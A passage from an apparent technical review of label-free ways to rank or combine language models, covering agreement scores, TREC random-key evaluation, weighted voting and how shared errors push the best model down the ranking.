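Smoothie-Local beat the best single model in both pools, which no overall ranking could do. Using a different embedding model changed Smoothie-Local's accuracy by less than a point.

Performance was best with a neighborhood of one input and declined steadily as neighborhoods grew. When Guha and colleagues instead took 20 neighbors from a separate set of inputs, accuracy dropped to 50.7% and 70.9% in the two pools, below the best single model in each. The gain therefore seems to depend on very close neighbors. Distances from one neighboring input may be enough to choose a good output, but they are too noisy to show which model is generally better at a kind of task.

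### Results with newer models

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and most were small for their time. Later comparisons have been less favorable to Smoothie. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5). Smoothie-Global averaged 60.5% over four datasets, and always using Qwen2.5 averaged 62.7%. Rozza and colleagues tested another pool of nine small models and measured 66.3% for Smoothie-Global and 75.0% for the best single model.

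In the four-model test, Smoothie-Global's score on each of the four datasets matches that of one of the two Qwen models. Because Smoothie-Global uses one model for a whole dataset, the match indicates which model it chose. The choice was right on GSM8K and AlpacaEval but wrong on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the Qwen models were the two weakest. Smoothie-Global scored 63.0% there, the same as Qwen2, while Llama scored 75.3% and a random choice scored 68.4%. Chen, Ji and colleagues did not measure the covariance of the models' errors, but the example with A, B and C would lead one to expect two related models to rank above better unrelated ones.

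The assumption that models make independent errors may also be less accurate for newer models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences models and human readers singled out in the same documents, and subtracted the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length. Agreement was +0.056 between two models from 2024 and +0.178 between two from 2026, which is 4.4 times the agreement between two readers. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but stopped at about the level of agreement between readers. If the readers' choices are the standard, the newest models increasingly depart from it in the same direction. In a pool of older and newer models, that would shorten the distances among the newest models and raise their scores, even if their outputs were no better.

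## Why can the best model rank below typical ones?

Agreement directly measures only how typical a model's answers are, and the best model's answers may not be typical. Researchers who evaluate search systems found this problem in 2001, and their experiments are still the clearest demonstration of it.

### Search systems graded with a random key

At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, research teams run their search systems on the same documents and search topics. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. People read the top documents from all the lists and mark the relevant ones, and these marks serve as the answer key.

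The organizers usually score a system by average precision, the measure described earlier for rankings of models, with relevant documents in place of the true top models. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system lists them first and third, it scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or 5/6.

Earlier work had shown that people often disagree about which documents are relevant, but that these disagreements barely affect the ranking of retrieval systems. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) tested how far this holds by discarding the human relevance judgments. They picked documents at random from the systems' top results and scored every system as if those documents were the relevant ones.

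In five years of TREC data, rankings made with a random answer key had a Kendall correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the official rankings. This means that 70–76% of the pairs of systems were in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking. However, the best systems ranked among the worst.

A random key works at all because systems tend to find the same relevant documents but different irrelevant ones. Soboroff (2024) reports in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that in the 1999 round, TREC-8, an average of 11 systems returned each relevant document and 3 returned each irrelevant one. The 2001 method improved most when the researchers kept duplicates, so that a document returned by ten systems had ten chances of being picked. A system then scored well if many other systems had returned the same documents.

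### Popularity instead of performance

In 2003 Aslam and Savell showed in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* that a much simpler calculation produces nearly the same ranking. They measured the similarity of two systems as the number of documents that both returned, divided by the number that at least one returned. Each system's score was its average similarity to all the others, the counterpart of average agreement. The table gives Kendall's correlations between the three rankings.

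| TREC round | Random key and official ranking | Average similarity and official ranking | Random key and average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The two methods' rankings agree with each other much more than either agrees with the official ranking. Aslam and Savell concluded that both methods measure "popularity" instead of "performance", and that the best systems suffer from a "tyranny of the masses" because they do something different from the rest. Their plots support this, showing that the methods agree especially closely on the best systems and that both rank them too low. The correlations alone don't prove it, since the methods could agree on the ordinary systems and disagree on the best.

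Soboroff accepts this explanation and calls the 2001 result a popularity contest. The best and worst systems both look bad in it because they return documents that the others don't.

The moderate correlations with the official ranking are also less impressive than they look. Carterette and Allan argue in *Research Methodology in Studies of Assessor Effort for Information Retrieval Evaluation* that almost any sensible method gets a positive correlation on these data, so zero is the wrong baseline. They estimated each document's probability of being relevant from where the systems ranked it. Of the documents with an estimate of 90% or more, only 23% were relevant in TREC-8, and 55% in the best year. Documents with higher estimates were still more often relevant, which was enough to rank the systems fairly accurately. A key that is mostly wrong can therefore put most systems in roughly the right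 order.

### Later tests on search systems

Several researchers tried to improve on the random key. Wu and Crestani (2003), in *Methods for ranking information retrieval systems without relevance judgements*, counted how often each system's documents appeared in the other systems' lists. According to *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), which reviews this work, they had the same trouble with the top systems, and the later methods often did not significantly outperform the original method.

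Spoerri (2007), in *Using the structure of overlap between search results to rank retrieval systems*, compared systems in random groups of five and measured what share of each system's documents none of the other four found. When Spoerri compared the five best systems of TREC-8 with one another, this share averaged almost 20%. Among the five worst, it was about 70%. Ranking systems by this share, lowest first, gave Spearman correlations of 0.70 to 0.93 with the official rankings of four TREC rounds. Spoerri reports that the top systems came out near the top, but not in the right order among themselves.

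Spoerri made the task easier, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier failures. Each team could enter several versions of its system, but Spoerri kept only each team's automatic version with the best official score. Choosing that version requires the answer key. The selection also excludes systems that used human help, which had taken first place in several rounds.

Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, repeated the test but chose each team's version without the key, taking the first by file name. Over five data sets, Spoerri's method had an average Kendall correlation of 0.43 with the true ranking. A simple method that counted how many systems returned each document and treated the most frequent 30% as relevant averaged 0.71.

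They also tried to give unusual systems more influence by building the key from only the half of the systems whose results differ most from the average. With all versions of the systems included, this lowered the average correlation from 0.73 to 0.51. That is not surprising, since the most unusual half includes bad systems as well as good ones.

Unlike the earlier researchers, Sakai and Lin found that the simple count did not seriously underestimate the top systems. They suggest that their data may have contained no truly novel system. However, the order at the top was still less accurate than the order overall. They calculated a version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and it was lower than the ordinary version on all five data sets. On the 2003 TREC data, for instance, the ordinary correlation was 0.56 and the top-weighted one was 0.40.

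The broadest test, *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2010), applied the random-key method to 16 TREC data sets, eight of which are in the table. A system counts as manual if a person intervened in producing its results.

| Data set | Systems | Kendall's correlation | Best system | Estimated rank of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 | 73 | 0.44 | manual | 57 |
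| TREC-8 | 129 | 0.54 | manual | 113 |
| TREC-10 | 97 | 0.64 | manual | 83 |
| Terabyte 2005 | 58 | 0.66 | automatic | 32 |
| Terabyte 2006 | 80 | 0.52 | automatic | 20 |
| Cross-language 2001 | 47 | 0.70 | automatic | 2 |
| Genomics 2007 | 66 | 0.56 | manual | 1 |
| Legal 2007 | 68 | 0.74 | manual | 4 |

The correlations for TREC-8 and Genomics 2007 are almost the same, but the best system ranked 113th in one and first in the other. Across the 16 data sets, the best system ranked first twice and in the lower half seven times.

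Hauff and colleagues conclude that the problem depends mainly on how much human help the best system had and is not inherent in the method. In TREC-6, four people spent more than 100 hours judging documents for the winning system. In Genomics 2007, people helped the winning system only by rewriting the queries.

This explains much of the variation, but it is only partly reassuring. The TREC-6 winner had a source of knowledge that its competitors lacked, which makes it the kind of leader people would most want a ranking to identify. Automatic winners did not always rank well either, coming 30th of 70, 32nd of 58 and 20th of 80 in the three Terabyte rounds.

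### Average agreement, one question at a time

The same effect follows from the definition of average agreement. One can calculate this average question by question instead of model by model, with the same result. For each question, find the share of the other models that gave this model's answer, then average the shares over all questions:

A_i = (1/Q) Σ_q s_i(q),

where Q is the number of questions and s_i(q) is the share of the other models that gave the same answer as model i to question q.

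This formula doesn't use the correct answers. To get the highest score against a given set of other models, a model would have to give their most popular answer to every question, whether or not it was correct. If the model replaced a popular wrong answer with the correct one, its accuracy would rise but its score would fall.

Under the formula, a leader L ranks below another model T exactly when, on the questions they answer differently, T's answers have more support on average from the remaining models. Questions they answer identically don't affect their order because they add the same amount to both scores. This is true whatever causes the errors. If errors are independent and the pool is competent, L's answers get more support on average, so L ranks first.

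Soboroff similarly argues that no system can score better than the answer key it is graded against, so if a model produces the key, the evaluation cannot measure anything better than that model. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade the others on a leaderboard. Models that were more accurate than the grader scored below their true accuracy, because the grader's mistakes counted against them. Less accurate models scored above theirs, because some of their mistakes matched the grader's. A consensus key likewise underrates any model that is more accurate than the consensus.

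### A leader that ties or comes last

Suppose five models give short written answers to 100 questions. All five are right on 70 of them. One model, the leader, is also right on 20 that the other four all miss, and none is right on the last 10. The leader is 90% accurate and the others are 70% accurate. The two versions of this pool in the table differ only in the wrong answers that the other four give to 15 of the questions.

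| Questions | Leader | Other four, scattered errors | Other four, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | all right | all right |
| 15 | right | four different wrong answers | the same wrong answer |
| 5 | right | four different wrong answers | four different wrong answers |
| 10 | wrong | wrong, with no two models matching | wrong, with no two models matching |

When the errors are scattered, any two models match only on the 70 questions that every model gets right. No two models match on the questions that only the leader gets right. All five models therefore have an average agreement of 70%, which does not reflect the leader's 20-point advantage.

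When the other four give the same wrong answer on 15 questions, they match one another on 85 questions and still match the leader on 70. Their average agreement is therefore (85 + 85 + 85 + 70)/4 = 81.25% each. The leader's average is still 70%, so it ranks last.

The models start tied, so a single shared error would have put the leader last. Each additional shared error raises the other four models' scores by 0.75 points.

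The other methods based on matching answers also fail here. The leader matches the consensus on 70 questions, while each of the other models matches it on 85. In a triplet that includes the leader, the other two models vote against it.

The scattered version is consistent with the earlier example, in which a distant leader came first by almost ten points. Errors in that example were independent, so the weaker models were right on different questions. The leader was usually right along with some of them, which gave it agreement that the models with wrong answers did not get. Here the other four are right on exactly the same questions, so the leader cannot gain agreement this way.

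Most real tests contain both kinds of question. Suppose that on some questions the leader and two of the other four models are right, while the remaining two give different wrong answers. Each of the three correct models matches half of the other models, and the two wrong ones match none. If the four take turns being right, each averages 25%, so the leader gains 25 percentage points on them. On a question where all four share a wrong answer, each of them matches 75% of the other models and the leader matches none, so it loses 75 points. The leader therefore needs three questions with a 25-point gain to offset one shared error, and 45 to offset the 15 in the example.

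### Why models give the same wrong answer

On some questions, one wrong answer looks better than the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. There were five questions that every model got wrong. On two of them, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the researchers observe that models tend to pick a concrete, plausible option instead.

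Shared misconceptions have a similar effect. Liu found that four models all gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of the graduate science questions in GPQA, but almost never did so on competition math. When Liu examined these errors, every model had in each case applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it didn't hold.

In other cases the question itself is at fault, or the models lack the information to answer it. The Colombian researchers give a likely cause for each of the ten questions that the models found hardest. Besides the two with a "both" or "none" answer:

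- two depended on a document that the prompt did not include;
- one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training;
- one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree;
- one contained an error, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)";
- one was about a recent or subtle rule, and one about the details of a particular case.

Ranking a model lower for disagreeing with the rest on an ambiguous or faulty question does little harm, since the model may match the key only by luck. The recent court ruling is more worrying because a model trained on newer data could be the only one that knows the ruling, and its correct answer would then count against it.

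Models also share more errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues analyzed 71 models on one leaderboard and looked at cases where two models both erred. The two gave the same wrong answer about 5.5 percentage points more often when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and only 2.2 points more often when they had the same developer. This suggests that strong models will still share errors even if they come from many different companies.

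Goel and colleagues doubt that stronger models make more similar mistakes just because they miss only the hardest questions and every model gets those wrong in the same way. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that agreement beyond what accuracy predicts was only slightly greater on harder questions. The trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but they leave its cause open.

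### When the popular answer is usually right

The main defense of agreement rankings is that most systems are competent on most questions, so popular answers are usually correct. Aslam and Savell themselves call this a justifiable "good faith" assumption and credit it with most of the methods' success. Sakai and Lin tested it on their five data sets, and in all five, documents returned by many systems were more likely to be relevant.

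This defense works well for the lower part of a ranking. When a typical model and a weak one give different answers, the typical model is usually right and most of the pool agrees with it. Comparing the leader with a typical model is harder, because many of their disagreements are on questions the typical model gets wrong. Other typical models often get those questions wrong too, and may give the same wrong answer. The same pool can therefore reliably separate weak models from typical ones and still misplace the leader. This happened on the news articles in the test by de-Marcos and colleagues, where the most accurate model ranked tenth of eleven.

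Agreement-based ranking also works when the best model is mainly better at questions the pool as a whole can answer. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, agreement with the consensus tracked accuracy almost perfectly even though the models often disagreed. In their faster mode, all four models gave the same answer for only 31.8% of the symbols, but at least three agreed on 68.9%. The best model was usually right along with a majority.

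Hauff and colleagues make a related argument about search topics. If a topic is easy, most systems put the relevant documents near the top, so popularity is a reasonable substitute for relevance. The random-key method's correlation with the true ranking varied widely by topic, from −0.11 to 0.82 on TREC-6. They therefore tried ranking systems using only the ten topics that seemed easiest, judging difficulty by how much the systems' results differed. This raised the correlation on nine of the 16 data sets and lowered it on seven.

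Choosing questions on which the models mostly agree may not help rank the best model correctly, even where it improves the ranking as a whole. Popular answers become more accurate, but the selection removes many of the questions that only the best model can answer, so fewer remain that distinguish it from the others.

The Colombian results, from one pool of recent models, support both parts of the defense: agreement carried information about accuracy, and the most accurate model was not an outlier. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, the four most accurate (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2) formed a tight cluster, although they came from four developers. The two least accurate were farthest from the rest.

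The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 questions, and Gemini was right on 90.5%, so Gemini was right and the majority wrong on at least 19 questions. Scoring against the consensus would count those correct answers as errors.

The test also had 22 questions that only one to three models answered correctly. A model that was right on one of these matched at most two of the other 14. Each model that was wrong matched about 10 or 11, assuming the wrong models chose the same option 87% of the time, as they did on average over the whole test. A model that got all 22 right would therefore have had roughly four to six points less average agreement than one that got them all wrong. Gemini led the average model by about 16 points in accuracy, so it could make up such a loss on the many questions where the right answer was also the popular one. But it led the runner-up, Claude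 Opus 4.5, by only 3.6 points, and a few shared errors could reverse a lead that small.

Sakai and Lin suggest that majority votes may work poorly in the early years of a task, when teams are trying many different techniques, and better once the systems are similar. If they are right, agreement is least dependable just after one team finds a better technique and before the others copy it.

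## Does giving more weight to reliable models remove the bias?

A plain majority vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's. If reliable models' votes counted for more, the consensus answer could be right even where most of the pool is wrong, and the best model would get credit for correct answers that few others give. But nobody knows in advance which models are reliable. Full triplet ranking handles this by giving each model a reputation that depends on its own rank. Dawid and Skene's method, proposed in 1979 for human observers, estimates the correct answers and the reliabilities together.

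### Guessing the answers and the reliabilities in turn

The method is a loop.

1. Give every model the same reliability.
2. For each question, use the reliabilities to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct.
3. Set each model's new reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new reliabilities, and stop when they barely change.

Statisticians call this expectation–maximization. Rozza and colleagues use a simple version that gives each model e a single reliability π_e. If the pool gives m + 1 different answers to a question, they assume that model e gives the correct one with probability π_e and each of the m wrong ones with probability (1 − π_e)/m. They also assume that the models err independently.

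In step 2, the program takes each answer v in turn and supposes that it is correct. It multiplies together π_e for every model that gave v and (1 − π_e)/m for every model that gave something else. Dividing this product by the sum of the products for all the answers gives γ_q(v), the probability that v is the correct answer to question q. Step 3 is then

π_e = (1/Q) Σ_q γ_q(a_e),

where a_e is the model's own answer to question q and Q is the number of questions.

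For example, suppose three models each start with a reliability of 0.6, and two of them answer A while the third answers B. The product for A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the product for B is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.096) = 0.6. The question adds 0.6 to each of the first two models' totals and 0.4 to the third's.

The estimated reliability is a kind of consensus score. It measures how well a model's answers match the program's estimated answers, which spread probability over several options instead of picking one. Sorting the models by reliability gives a ranking.

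As the section on triplets explained, three models are enough to determine the reliabilities under the assumptions above, provided that questions have at least three options and none of the three is exactly as accurate as guessing. The proof by Rozza and colleagues gives a formula for the reliability of any model k. For each question, give a model's chosen option the value 1 − 1/K and every other option −1/K, where K is the number of options. Let A₂ be the average over questions of the products of two other models' values, summed over the options, and let A₃ be the same average with model k's values multiplied in as well. Then

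π_k = 1/K + (K − 1)/(K − 2) · A₃/A₂.

With two options, the formula would divide by zero. Agreement alone then can't distinguish an 80% accurate model from a 20% accurate one, because swapping the correct and incorrect answers to every question leaves the table unchanged.

### What the weights can do

Step 2 amounts to a weighted vote. Supposing that a model's answer is correct instead of wrong changes its factor in the product from (1 − π_e)/m to π_e. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the model's weight,

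w_e = log(π_e m/(1 − π_e)),

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. A model that does no better than guessing has a weight of zero, and a model that does worse has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

With four options, a 95% accurate model has a weight of 4.04 and a 70% accurate model has 1.95. The table shows what happens when the 95% model disagrees with one or more 70% models that all give the same answer. The last column assumes independent errors.

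| Number of 70% models | Their total weight | Probability that the 95% model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 86% |
| 2 | 3.89 | 53% |
| 3 | 5.84 | 14% |

The strong model outvotes two weaker ones but not three. Strong models that agree can overrule a larger group. For example, two models with 90% accuracy have a total weight of 6.59 and outvote three with 60% accuracy, whose total is 4.51, although the three would win a plain vote.

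Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that weighted voting is at least as accurate on average as any other way of combining the answers, provided that errors are independent, the options are in random order and the weights are computed from the models' true accuracies. Following a single model is equally accurate only if its weight is at least the sum of the other models' weights, so that they cannot outvote it even when they all agree. On four-option questions, a model would need to be 99.1% accurate to meet this condition against three models that are each 70% accurate, and 99.9% accurate against four.

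The requirement is even stricter for short written answers, which can be wrong in many ways. With 1,000 possible answers, two agreeing models that are each 70% accurate outvote any model that is less than 99.98% accurate. Independent models would almost never pick the same wrong answer out of 999, so the method treats a match as near proof of correctness, which is a serious mistake when the match comes from a shared error.

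Weighting can still help the best model in a pool a great deal when the others are weak. In one test, Ai and colleagues had models predict whether mothers in India would listen to an automated health call. In two pools that combined GPT-4o with three weaker models, a plain vote was right 78.1% and 74.7% of the time. A weighted vote with reliabilities estimated without labels was right 85.3% of the time in both. The best single model in the study had the same score, so the weighted vote probably just followed GPT-4o. A second way of estimating the reliabilities gave 81.2% and 79.8%.

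### Nine small models

Rozza and colleagues tested their version on nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used 1,560 questions: 600 each from ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, 240 from MMLU and 120 from GSM8K. The models' accuracies ranged from 24.4% to 75.0%, with five below 50%. The researchers estimated the models' reliabilities on half of the questions, scored the combined answers on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

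They also tried a version that takes eight answers from each model. A model that answers A six times and B twice then gives three quarters of its weight to A and one quarter to B. The last two columns of the table divide the questions by whether the correct answer was the single most common one in the pool. It was for 60.9% of them. For another 33.3%, at least one model gave the correct answer, but a wrong answer was at least as common. No model was right on the rest.

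| Method | All questions | Correct answer most common | Correct answer tied or outnumbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Eight answers per model, equal weights | 71.4% | 96.8% | 37.2% |
| One answer per model, estimated weights | 72.3% | 94.0% | 45.3% |
| One answer per model, weights from labels | 73.0% | 95.9% | 43.9% |
| Eight answers per model, estimated weights | 76.9% | 95.7% | 55.5% |
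| Eight answers per model, weights from labels | 76.2% | 95.6% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 75.0% | – | – |

The last column shows that weighting can overrule a mistaken majority. Even with one answer per model, it raised accuracy on the outnumbered answers from 6.2% to 45.3%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Weights from labels were not clearly better than weights from estimated reliabilities, so the estimates were good enough for this purpose.

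The pool of models suited the method. On the questions in the last column, an average of 2.4 of the nine models gave the correct answer, so a model that was right was usually not the only one. Many of the models that were wrong were barely better than guessing, and the loop could detect this from the other questions.

The weighted vote compares less favorably with the best single model overall, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With one answer per model, the vote was 2.7 points less accurate than Qwen. With eight answers per model, it was more accurate than Qwen, but most of that lead came from GSM8K, where Qwen was weak and a small OLMo model was the best in the pool. The vote beat Qwen by 20 points on GSM8K. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where Qwen was the best model, the two were within 0.2 points of each other.

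For ranking, the estimated reliabilities matter more than the combined answers. Rozza and colleagues tested two estimators proposed by Ai and colleagues, comparing the estimates with the models' true accuracies on the 1,440 multiple-choice questions. One estimator finds the accuracies that, under the agreement formula, best fit the observed agreement rates. The other builds an answer key from an adjusted vote and measures how often each model matches it. Both had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the true accuracies, which in a pool of nine models corresponds to about two swaps between neighbors. Rozza and colleagues report that their own method ranked the models in the same order. This is a good result, though the models' accuracies spanned 50 points, which made them fairly easy to rank.

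Both estimators overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 points respectively. Shared errors would have this effect because they increase agreement between models, which raises the accuracy estimates.

### Wrong solutions and false confidence

The loop can also settle on a very inaccurate solution. With one answer per model, Rozza and colleagues found a second solution on all ten splits, in which the strongest models had very low reliabilities and negative weights. Its answers were correct on about 9% of the questions. Yet this solution was better than the one they used by the method's own criterion, the probability of the observed answers under the estimated reliabilities.

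The starting point determined which of the two solutions the loop reached. A starting reliability of 0.6 always led to the good solution, and 0.3 always led to the bad one. Of 200 random starts, 56 also led to the bad one. The proof that the answers determine the reliabilities does not rule this out, because it applies only to data that follow the method's assumptions exactly. With eight answers per model, only 3 of 250 runs went wrong.

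The loop collapsed more easily in small pools. When the researchers counted a model's eight answers as one piece of evidence instead of eight, it collapsed in 58 of 84 pools of three models, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. They suggest checking how often the estimated answers match the plain majority, which requires no labels. On one split, collapsed solutions matched it on 17% of questions and the others on 67%. A cutoff of 40% caught 54 of the 58 collapses and wrongly flagged 2 of the 26 sound solutions. However, the check relies on the majority usually being right, so it would also reject a correct solution in a pool that was mostly wrong.

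Even the good solution is overconfident. On average it assigned a probability of 99.1% to the answer it chose, but only 76.9% of those answers were correct. Part of the overconfidence comes from counting eight answers from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence, but the average probability was still 91.7% when the eight answers counted as one. We therefore can't use these probabilities to estimate how often the key is wrong, which is the missing quantity in the bound on consensus scoring.

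The obvious fix is to have the method assume that models share errors. Rozza and colleagues added a "lure" to each question, a wrong answer that a whole group of models tends to give, and estimated how susceptible each model was to it. In one version, related models shared a lure; in the other, the entire pool did. With one answer per model, neither version changed accuracy by more than 0.05 points. With eight answers each, accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the first version and 0.4 in the second.

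This happened even though two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independence would predict, whether or not they were related. A likely reason for the failure is that the program has to tell lures from correct answers, and the two look alike in unlabeled data because both are answers that many models give.

### Weighting the questions as well

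Apartsin and Aperstein's weighting has no loop. It raised the Spearman correlation from 0.88 to 0.95 on thirteen models, and most of the improvement came from weighting the questions. Each question's weight is proportional to the variance of the models' scores on it, so questions on which all the models score alike get almost no weight. Nearly half of the questions had a weight close to zero.

Question weights suit a pool of very unequal models like this one, but they may help the leader less. If answers are scored only as right or wrong and a share p of the models is right, a question's variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when half of the models are right. In a pool of thirteen, a question that only one model gets right has a variance of 0.071, compared with 0.249 for a question that six get right, so it counts only 29% as much. The weights favor questions that separate the upper half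 of the pool from the lower half over those that set the leader apart.

Apartsin and Aperstein also tested when judge weights fail. Random judges did no harm, even when six joined a panel of four. But when five judges with the same systematic error joined four competent ones, the five agreed with one another, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

They conclude that the judges should come from different companies, whose models are unlikely to share a bias. This looks optimistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek.

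### Pools of strong models

Kohli also tested directly whether weights make up for shared errors. The nine models labeled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and for RewardBench, which of two responses is better. For the first three datasets, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

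The last column gives the accuracy Kohli calculated a majority vote would have if each model kept its own error pattern but the models erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weights estimated without labels | Weights from labels | Best single model | Majority vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
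| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting made almost no difference, even when it used the labels. On three of the four datasets, the best single model beat every kind of vote by at least 1.7 points, but identifying that model requires the labels.

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If the errors of k models have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the models are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and no choice of weights could correct those errors.

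Weighting achieved so little here partly because the models shared errors and partly because their accuracies on MNLI were close, ranging from 64.4% to 71.8%. With three options, these correspond to log-odds weights of 1.29 and 1.63, so the weighted vote is almost the same as a plain one. A model that leads by only a few points gains little from weighting, even if the program estimates its accuracy perfectly.

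Ai and colleagues found similar results on MMLU. They combined GPT-4o, Phi-4, a Qwen model and a Llama model on 109,820 questions. The weighted vote was right on 90.4%, the plain vote on 89.3% and the best single model on 91.0%. Their theorem implies that the weighted vote should have beaten the best model, since no model came close to outweighing the other three combined. In a simulation with independent errors and accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the ideal weighted vote beat the best model by five points. The real models therefore probably shared too many errors for the theorem to apply, though imperfect weights may also have contributed.

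The researchers then selected the 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The plain vote was right on only 17.2% of these and the weighted vote on only 24.8%. A plain vote can be right here only if the other two models both give the correct answer and the tie is broken in their favor. The weighted vote's gain probably comes mostly from breaking such ties in favor of the stronger pair.

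Ai and colleagues also tried a rule that Prelec and colleagues had devised for human crowds whose majority is mistaken. It chooses the answer that gets more votes than expected, where the expectation here comes from the models' usual patterns of agreement. Ai and colleagues prove that when errors are independent, this rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected margin than a plain vote does. The rule was less accurate than the plain vote in all 16 pools they tried on MMLU, but more accurate in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback, where models choose the better of two responses. With four models and two options, ties are common, and the rule may have helped mainly by settling them.

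Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so weights may become less useful as models improve. The largest weights would then go to the models most likely to repeat one another's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more than the majority vote got right. The researchers conclude that no method without labels could close this gap. Their evidence comes from a plain vote and doesn't support so broad a conclusion, but the results with weighted votes give little reason to expect weighting to do much better.

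### One round of reweighting

The five-model example with shared errors from the previous section shows what goes wrong. The leader is 90% accurate and the other four are each 70% accurate. All five models agree on 70 of the 100 questions, the other four give the same wrong answer on 15, and all five answers differ on the last 15.

The initial guess for each question is the most common answer, but where all five answers differ, each gets a probability of one fifth. The leader matches the guess on 70 questions and gets another 15 × 0.2 = 3 from the 15 questions where all five differ, so its estimated reliability is 73%. Each of the other models also matches on the 15 shared errors, so its estimated reliability is 88%.

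We can now use these reliabilities as weights. On the 15 shared errors there are only two answers, so m is 1. The leader's weight is log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, and each other model's is log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. Weighting turns the 4-to-1 vote against the leader into an 8-to-1 vote. On the scattered questions, it lowers the probability of the leader's answer from 20% to 8%, including on the five where only the leader is right.

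| | True accuracy | First estimate | After one reweighting | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 71.1% |
| Each of the others | 70% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

Each round makes the leader look slightly worse. Rozza and colleagues leave out unanimous questions when they estimate reliabilities, which would make the gap much larger. The first estimates from the remaining 30 questions would be 10% for the leader and 60% for the others.

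Even starting the program with the true accuracies would not help. On the shared errors, the leader would have a weight of 2.20 and the other four 0.85 each, or 3.39 together, so the wrong answer would still win. The leader would need an accuracy above 96.7% to outweigh them. After one round, the estimates are 80.9% for the leader and 83.4% for the others, and further rounds lead to the same final values as before.

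This happens because the program counts the four matching answers as independent evidence. If it counted them as a single vote, the leader would win by 2.20 to 0.85. To do that, it would need information showing that the four models agree because of a shared mistake rather than because they are all correct.

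## How much does the ranking depend on which models are included?

Unlike its accuracy on a test, a model's average agreement depends on which other models are included. Adding or removing a model can change how the others rank, because it agrees with some of them more than with others and so shifts their scores by different amounts.

The order of two models i and j depends only on how often each agrees with the rest of the pool. Adding a model therefore raises i relative to j exactly when the new model agrees with i on more questions than with j. If the new model errs independently and does better than guessing, it tends to agree more with the more accurate of the two. If it is closely related to j, it will usually agree more with j, even if j is less accurate.

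### Copies of the weakest model

Suppose models A, B, C and D are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% accurate, make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer. Two models then agree only when both are right, so A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of questions. The table shows each model's average agreement before and after adding exact copies of D.

| Model | Accuracy | Original pool | One copy of D added | Two copies of D added |
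|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63.0% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| B | 80% | 58.7% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| C | 70% | 53.7% | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| D | 60% | 48.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The original ranking is correct, but adding one copy of D, the worst model, puts D first. The copy agrees with D on every question and with A on only 54%. More questions would not correct the ranking, because these are the expected values.

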